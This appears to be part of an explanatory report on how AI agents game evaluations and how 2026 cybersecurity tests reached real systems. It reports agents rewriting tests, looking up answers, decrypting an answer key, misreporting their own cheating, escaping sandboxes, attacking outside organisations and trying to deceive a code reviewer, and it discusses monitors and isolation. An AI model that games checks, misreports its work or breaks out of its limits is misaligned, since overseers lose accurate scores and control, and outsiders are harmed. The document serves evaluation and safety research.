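Such errors may also fall mainly on particular groups. Topaz and Bahl describe a test of seven programs that try to detect AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. These programs analyze text, not video, so the figure doesn't apply to proctoring software. But it is a good reason to check a system's error rate for each group before trusting the system.

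### Separating less cheating from worse conditions

When scores fall under supervision, the cause could be less cheating, worse testing conditions or both. Comparing scores before and after the change, as with ACCA's pass rates, cannot separate these causes. Comparing candidates who chose to stay at home with those who chose a centre cannot separate them either, because the two groups may differ in ability and honesty.

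A better study would randomly assign candidates to the two settings and give everyone two kinds of questions: some that a chatbot or search engine can answer and some that neither can. Worse conditions should lower scores on both kinds, while less cheating should lower scores only on the questions where outside help works. Suppose that candidates average 75% at home and 65% in a centre on the questions that AI can answer, and 62% and 59% on the others:

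Effect of conditions = 62 − 59 = 3 points

Effect of less cheating = (75 − 65) − (62 − 59) = 7 points

This assumes that conditions affect both kinds of questions equally. If anxiety lowers scores more on hard reasoning questions, and those are also the ones AI can't answer, the calculation will understate the effect of cheating. The stakes would also have to be real. Rismanchian and colleagues came close to this design, but nobody randomly assigned the students in their data to a setting. To learn about disabled candidates, researchers would need to recruit enough of them to report their results separately.

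Another approach is to vary only students' access to AI and keep the supervision the same. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports such an experiment at Georgia Tech in spring 2025. All 112 students took two midterms under the same proctoring software, and each could use AI on one of them, chosen at random. Scores were better with AI access only when students were well prepared to use the tools. Everyone could use course notes and nobody could copy and paste, which probably reduced the benefit of AI. Cheating at home may therefore help more than AI access did in this experiment.

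Questions that AI can't answer are also becoming harder to find. Rismanchian and colleagues expect their graph problems to become solvable by AI as models learn to read images and operate a browser. Researchers would therefore have to try their questions on current models before each study, or they could mistake cheating for the effect of worse conditions.

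## How do AI models and their developers game open evaluations?

Researchers who study cheating in remote exams mostly have to infer it from scores, because nobody saw what the students did at home. Testers of AI agents have better evidence, because their software usually keeps a transcript of what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their output.

There are often too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the agency had three AI models review its old transcripts. Each model received the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known tricks, and rated from 1 to 10 how confident it was that the agent had cheated. CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people then checked each successful cheat. The method can still miss cheating, so CAISI's figures for how often agents cheat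 are lower bounds.

### Finding the answer or fooling the scoring

CAISI's logs include both solution contamination (finding the answer) and grader gaming (fooling the scoring). The clearest examples of solution contamination come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks taken from past competitions for human hackers, who often post their solutions afterwards. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 got the hidden string that solves a task from the web, and one in which the older o3 did. Agents also found a string that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file, which they could do without an internet connection.

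On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, cheating was rare on average but unevenly spread across models. o3 made all the successful lookups of newer code, on 2 of 498 tasks, and o4-mini did all the detected grader gaming, passing five tasks by removing checks or adding code that worked only for the test. Those five tasks added about one percentage point to o4-mini's score (5 / 498 ≈ 1.0%), which would have made a rival that kept to the rules look worse by comparison.

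The highest rate, 4.8%, was on CVE-Bench, the security test in which some agents crashed the server. CAISI's version had only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in the same few, so the rate probably reflects those tasks more than the models.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. Agents also rewrote the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. So a low rate of successful cheating may mean only that the testers closed the obvious loopholes.

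CAISI's *Background* argues that a score loses validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. This standard doesn't depend on what the model intended.

### Answers on the open web

An agent that searches the web can come across the test itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, and on two other question sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. In one case, an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

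Those questions might simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam would be small:

0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points

Half a point matters only when models are nearly tied, as the leading ones sometimes are. But the study's detector only checked Hugging Face addresses for the name of the test, so it missed copies on blogs, in papers and elsewhere. The 3% also does not apply to every agent. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's previews.

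*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. An agent's search may turn up the benchmark's name, context about the question, or the answer itself. Evaluators who count only leaked answers miss agents that have found out which test they are taking, which can be enough for an agent to start searching for the answers.

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, records that Anthropic's model recognised that it was in a test, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure information online. Seven months earlier, Han and colleagues had warned that more capable agents might get past simple encryption. They had also recommended BrowseComp as a better test for search agents because it measures searching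 skill. Since agents need to search online to take the test, a tester can't prevent this by cutting off their internet access.

The effect on Claude's score was tiny. In the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, Anthropic reports that better detection flagged three more unintended solutions. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 solutions, blocked the leaked pages and reran the problems, and the agents still got eight of them right.

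A much larger effect appeared on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes, mostly from the public web. When Cursor removed the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

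Retrieving a fix is not proof that a model couldn't have written one. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points. Even if the whole drop came from those tasks, Opus 4.8 would still have solved about three quarters of them without the public fix:

(55 − 14) / 55 ≈ 75%

The restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation, which could explain some of the drop. This effect is probably small, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions.

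### How often do models try?

CAISI's figures for successful cheating are a poor measure of how often models attempt it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published rates of unprompted cheating attempts on its own capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any shortcut to the goal that breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope.

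All five models did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Developer | Runs with detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

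The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs. With that many runs, chance alone could move the rate by about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models may well be luck.

Common methods included searching for solutions online, probing the evaluation software and attacking systems outside the task. In the most extreme case, AISI had mistakenly made a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. In other incidents in 2026, agents under test did reach real systems.

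An AI monitor detected the cheating. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had already identified, but still treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks that are deliberately easy to cheat on, gives the method some outside support, since it found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Cases that depend on what the rules allow are harder to judge, and a cheat that looks like honest work could escape both the monitor and the people who check it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, but it can say only that it knows of no cheat that got past this review.

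When asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they reported the action but called it permitted, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was no more reliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

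AISI found no clear trend in attempts to cheat as models became more capable, and suggests that training methods matter more. But it tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to rule out a trend. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. Cursor also found larger gaps for newer Claude models, though not for GPT models.

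These findings may be compatible, because AISI counts attempts while Cursor measures how much a score falls when the model can't access the answers. A more capable model could try just as often but succeed more, so the drop in scores would grow while the rate of attempts stayed flat.

### When the score depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on a set of software tasks. The model cheated so much that METR could not give it a reliable score. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

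METR reports its results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. It doesn't mean how long the model can work. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each and fits a curve of this form:

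P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here, t is the expert's time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

The same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol gave three very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
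| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The upper end of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and it did not consider even the 11.3-hour estimate robust.

Discarding the tainted runs removes the evidence that matters most, even though it seems neutral. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at two-hour tasks, with eight honest successes, one honest failure and one cheat. It also makes ten attempts at 32-hour tasks, with one honest success, one honest failure and eight cheats.

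| Treatment of cheating runs | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 32-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5.8 hours |
| Count as successes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | none (success never falls to 50%) |
| Discard | 8 of 9 | 1 of 2 | 32 hours |

After discarding runs, the tester has only two left on long tasks. If both had succeeded, the curve would never have fallen to 50% and there would be no time horizon to report. METR had the same problem on a larger scale, because discarding runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks.

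More runs would narrow the interval but could leave it centred on the wrong number. Discarding the runs in which a model cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded as often as it did in its honest runs. This overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, while counting those runs as failures understates its ability if it cheats because a shortcut is quicker. There is some evidence for both kinds of cheating. AISI's most extreme case occurred on an impossible task, whereas Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of the problems whose fixes it had looked up.

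METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This was a sensible fallback, but it made an independent evaluation depend partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions.

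*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which its staff scored evaluations that models had designed. Longer tasks let METR measure greater capabilities, but they don't stop cheating. Human scoring removes the automatic grader that a model could fool, but it takes staff time.

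### Picking the best of many models

Developers can also inflate a score even when the model does nothing wrong during the test. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

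A rating based on limited votes is partly luck, so picking the highest of several ratings tends to favor lucky ones. Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model, and luck shifts each copy's rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the luck is normally distributed, the best of 10 copies will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation that runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose between scores can exploit this noise by picking the highest one.

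The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the spread between versions in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the published model.

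Fresh votes remove luck but leave real differences between versions, and Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is a good thing. This is a fair defence if "best" means best for users generally. But the versions may instead differ in how well they suit the people who vote on Arena, and then picking the top-rated one raises the rating more than it improves the product.

The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's initial response missed the main problem, that companies could hide their weaker results. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions, subject to capacity. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the rating provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several Cohere employees co-wrote the study, and Cohere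 competes on the ranking, while Arena was defending its own product.

### Training towards the test

Companies that enter many models in Arena also collect many of its users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data. When they trained versions of a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

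Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure Arena ratings. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a test can rank existing models in the same order as Arena and respond differently to this kind of training. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train towards a known style of question, but weaker evidence of how many places they would gain on Arena.

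Developers may be able to game METR's tasks in the same way. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. METR had published descriptions of the larger collection that most of its tasks came from. A developer could train on similar material, much of it security contests and machine learning, and succeeding on one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's time horizon.

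The post does not accuse any company of doing this. Developers have commercial reasons to improve their models at coding and security anyway, so deliberate gaming is hard to distinguish from ordinary product work. One METR employee replied that the upward trend holds with other curves, and one of the original researchers agreed that the number and range of tasks were a serious limitation. A model trained this way may really have improved at those tasks, but it would be a mistake to assume that it improved equally at everything else.

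### Is it cheating to look something up?

A programmer who finds and reuses an existing fix for a bug has done the job well, so it can seem strange to penalise an agent for doing the same. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* accepts that internet access is sometimes necessary, or the most realistic way to measure what a model can do. The agents in CAISI's tests mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI also found that it had been too strict in telling models not to look up any additional information about a security flaw, since a human researcher would normally download and inspect the affected program.

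Whether a lookup spoils the result depends on what the score is meant to measure. Jain argues that wide access can belong in a test of how agents work with a real codebase, but that it changes the meaning of a bug-fixing score. A company that wants an agent to fix new bugs in private code learns little from the agent's success at finding public fixes, because nobody has published fixes for those bugs. Someone who maintains old public software might count the same search as a useful skill.

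The argument also applies to grader gaming. An attacker who only wants to take a server offline does not care whether an agent exploits the intended flaw or floods the server with traffic. Flooding the server is therefore a real success in a test of whether a model can disrupt a service, but a false one in a test of whether it can exploit a particular flaw.

The objection is weaker when the instructions forbid the shortcut, as some of AISI's did. Such behaviour is also worth measuring because it occurs outside tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from its employees, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

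Testers who allow lookups should say so when they publish a score. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which to use. Cursor's two results for Opus 4.8, 87.1% and 73.0%, show how much a reader could misjudge a model by comparing scores from different conditions.

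## What does testing an AI model offline gain and lose?

Testing a model offline means running it in a sandbox with no internet access. Testers often do this to stop agents from looking up answers. They gained another reason in July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and others disclosed that models had gone beyond their cybersecurity tests and attacked, or tried to attack, real organisations. But an agent may perform worse without the internet than it would in real use, so an offline test of dangerous abilities could make a model look safer than it is.

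### Levels of isolation

Testers can isolate an agent to different degrees, and people use "offline" for more than one of them.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What the tester has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet | Almost anything | The agent, and whoever is watching it |
| Allowlist | Addresses that the tester has approved | Every service on the list |
| No internet except the link to the model | Files and machines inside the sandbox | The sandbox and its settings |
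| Air gap | Files and machines inside the sandbox | The people who carry data in and out |

An allowlist restricts a sandbox to approved network addresses. It can let an agent install packages, which are ready-made software that programmers build on, without letting it search the web. But an approved address may offer more than the tester intended. For example, a site that distributes software may also hold other people's solutions to the test.

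Most leading models run only on computers that their developers control, so even a well-sealed test usually needs one connection to those computers. A control program sends the model a description of the task, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the output. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time. The tester must also make sure that the developer's service isn't searching the web for the model, because sealing the sandbox would not prevent that.

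An air gap means that the test system has no network connection to the outside world. Air gaps are rare in tests of leading models because the model and the test have to be in the same place. Either the developer gives the tester the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with the right hardware could use to run it, and risks losing control of the model, or the tester gives the developer the test and risks leaking the questions. One side has to take that risk unless special hardware can keep each side's secret from the other. If a model's weights are public, a tester can avoid this problem by downloading the model and running it on a disconnected machine, although the largest models need expensive hardware.

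### Measuring what a model can do without the answer

Testers who find cheating in a transcript still don't know whether the model could have done the task honestly. This is why METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours. If the tester reruns the task with the shortcut blocked, the model has to do it honestly or fail.

Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro shows how much this can matter. If Cursor had counted the 63% of successes in which Claude Opus 4.8 apparently looked up the fix as failures, the model's score would have fallen from 87.1% to:

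(1 − 0.63) × 87.1 ≈ 32%

When Cursor restricted the model's access, the model still scored 73.0%. Marking down the suspicious runs would therefore have hidden more than half of what the model could do without the public fix. A rerun takes extra computing time, but it lets evaluators measure the model's ability instead of guessing at it.

### How tests reached real systems

The incidents that testers disclosed in the summer of 2026 had three different causes. OpenAI's sandbox failed, the testing company Irregular left sandboxes connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose.

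OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the data-sharing site, mainly to find solutions to the test. They gained nothing by it. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, and carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring would require more.

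The sandbox had no direct internet access. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it explained that the models' only network access was to a service inside the company's network for installing packages. The failure involved that service. Copying the packages into the sandbox beforehand and disconnecting the service would have closed this route, although a capable model might have found another.

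The agents were also unusually persistent on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Many agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged messages during the incident, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed. Per task, the unsolved ones were far more likely to come up than the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

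Agents may simply have spent longer on the hardest tasks and so had more time to discuss them. But AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, so difficulty is probably part of the explanation.

Irregular's sandboxes, by contrast, were already open to the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six involved Irregular's test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, which affected how they interpreted what they found, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a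 fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model accessed a database with several hundred rows of that company's data.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure the risk of leaving a sandbox open, because the total includes many runs in properly sealed sandboxes. After Anthropic later searched far more widely, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the count had risen to four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built.

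Other developers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website during a test that should have been offline, and OpenAI (2026) reported this the following week. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta was also affected. Willison quotes a news report in which Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular.

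One company's mistakes therefore affected tests of models from four developers. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent check, but if they all hire the same one, their tests will share its faults. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests.

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for reviewing it, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that any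 of the actions caused real harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. That implies the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

These percentages are poor estimates of how each model would behave in a new test, because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI's wording of the task also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

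Fixing one of these causes would have done little about the others. A stronger sandbox would not have helped AISI, since none of its agents tried to break out. Checking the settings might well have helped Irregular, but OpenAI had tested its sandbox and still missed the flaws that the models found.

Better monitoring could have limited the damage in all three cases. OpenAI had systems that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a machine. It stopped the runs within about an hour, but the activity had already gone on for up to three days.

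OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Staff also have to act on a warning. One OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how serious the problem was.

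Most of these details come from the organisations whose tests went wrong, which have an interest in how the events are described. Some have let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own report on the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Anthropic has signed an agreement, initially for eight weeks, that gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it.

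### The rules testers now use

CAISI set its rules in late 2025, when its main concern was cheating. It runs coding tests fully offline, but in security tests it lets agents install packages and visit specific approved sites. It plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach and adjust the rules if they block too much or too little. The security-test rule allows at least as much access as OpenAI's sandbox did when it failed, so a tester who adopts it now needs to be confident that the approved services are secure as well as that they contain no test answers.

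Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets stricter conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The default for all such tests is a sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection should be the link to the model, and the tester should keep the access keys for that link outside the sandbox. The tester must also check the settings before every evaluation, to prevent the kind of mistake that left Irregular's sandboxes open.

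Anthropic also wants testers to use the model to test the sandbox before a series of runs. The model should look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. This check is sensible because the model may find flaws that the staff would miss. But a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. A model may find a way out on the thousandth run that it did not find in the first ten, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

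During the test, a monitor has to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes outside the agreed limits. The instructions must state those limits as rules ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts about the environment, which may be false. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first have to work out whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that breaks the limits.

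Another condition is that testers confirm every task can be solved. This should remove one cause of bad behaviour, but it's harder to meet in tests meant to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. These need tasks that no model has solved yet, or the best models will all get full marks. A tester can satisfy both requirements by having a human expert solve each task first, but the hardest tasks could take weeks, and OpenAI concedes that some ExploitGym tasks may have no known solution.

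AISI promised three changes after its incident: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had made all three. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be standard in its cybersecurity tests. AISI already had detailed network controls on all its other evaluations.

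The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. The guidance is for any organisation that tests AI for cybersecurity work, particularly with a model's safeguards switched off. The agency advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools or network access. It also advises them to give the agent only limited permissions and short-lived passwords that they can quickly cancel, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

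The directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's experience supports this warning. Its prompt identified the networks that agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, yet some agents still acted against outsiders. The prompt did not specify how they could use the internet, so a clearer one might have helped. Anthropic believes that clearer limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet in Irregular's tests. A better prompt takes little effort and is worth writing, but a tester can't know in advance that the model will follow it.

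These are official advice, conditions of access and the testers' own practices, not laws. In the EU, however, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers.

### Pauses, computing power and staff time

The most visible cost was delay. Some of the pauses affected safety tests, and others affected the training of new models.

| Organisation | What it paused | For how long |
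|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | From 23 July; running again by 31 August |
| AISI | Its highest-risk cybersecurity tests | About nine weeks, until around 1 October |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |

Anthropic paused internal tests for less time than tests by outside partners. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and had not restarted all of them by the end of August. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results. It often uses sandboxes like those in tests, so a weakness in one can affect the other.

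The most important effect of AISI's pause may have been on safety. If a developer had released a model in August or September, AISI could not have run its most demanding cybersecurity tests on it first. Stopping was still reasonable because the alternative was to keep running tests that had targeted real people. But when few organisations can do this kind of testing, a security failure at one of them leaves a gap that others can't easily fill.

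The sandbox failure in the Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for OpenAI's delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident.

Monitoring is a continuing cost. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The figure is easy to misread as a fifth of all the company's computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors. If it monitored 30% of its inference, for example, the extra load on inference as a whole would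 be:

0.30 × 20% = 6%

OpenAI also says that the cost varies substantially between workloads. Part of the system examines the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more expensive AI investigators, so a test that produces many false alarms would presumably cost more to monitor.

Investigating a breach is expensive too. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who estimated that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face hack, not counting wages. Testers should weigh this cost of poor isolation against the price of isolating a model well.

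Nobody has given a comparable figure for the staff time. Several AISI teams worked on its changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work. Under its own rule for serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, so it needs people available around the clock to meet that rule. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this was for the whole company and happened in the spring, before it knew of the incidents, so the number doesn't measure the staff time spent on isolating its tests.

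Large developers can check a sandbox before every evaluation and monitor each run more easily than a university group or a small non-profit can, because the work requires much the same expertise whatever the tester's size. Strict conditions could therefore leave outside testing to a few specialised companies, and Irregular's mistakes have already shown the risk of depending on one. Developers could reduce that risk by giving smaller testers a ready-made sandbox, but the testers would then be less independent of the company whose model they are judging.

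### When an offline score is too low

Agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes. In CAISI's security tests, some consulted FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their known factors. Some encryption is secure only if nobody can factor a particular large number. A human attacker would check the database in seconds, whereas an agent without it might spend hours on the calculation or give up.

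An offline score is hard to interpret when the test is meant to find the upper limit of a danger, because the model may lack documentation and tools that would help it. Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 45% offline but could complete 55% with documentation and ordinary tools. Based on the offline test, the developer would not add the safeguards, even though attackers would have the documentation.

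Low offline scores are less of a problem for a company choosing between two coding models than for a safety tester. If both models score 10 points lower offline, their ranking stays the same. The ranking could change if one model depends more on documentation than the other, but the company can find out by trying both on its own work. A safety tester has no equally harmless way to discover that a score was too low.

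According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular argued that models need internet access if testers are to measure their cybersecurity abilities fully, even though it had provided that access unintentionally in the tests that went wrong. Irregular sells such tests and had just been blamed for several breaches, so it has an interest in defending them. But AISI, which has no product to sell, gave its agents internet access for much the same reason.

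Internet access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model can look up published walkthroughs for many capture-the-flag tasks but would not find one for a company's private network. The most realistic test would allow documentation and block walkthroughs, but both may be on the same website.

Running the same tasks offline and online at least gives a range. If the internet never makes an agent worse, its score with documentation but without the answers should lie between the two scores. In Cursor's audit, those scores were 14 points apart for Opus 4.8 but less than one point apart for the older Opus 4.6. However, Cursor tested coding, and it also removed the code's history when it restricted internet access. An agent might lose much more by going offline in a security test, where it often needs specialised tools.

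Testers can recover some of the lost realism by copying packages and documentation into the sandbox before the test. Since CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install software, this might cover much of what agents need. It also avoids a live service that fetches packages on request, which was the weak point at OpenAI. However, testers have to guess what the agent will need, and a test of a model's upper limit is partly meant to reveal approaches they did not think of.

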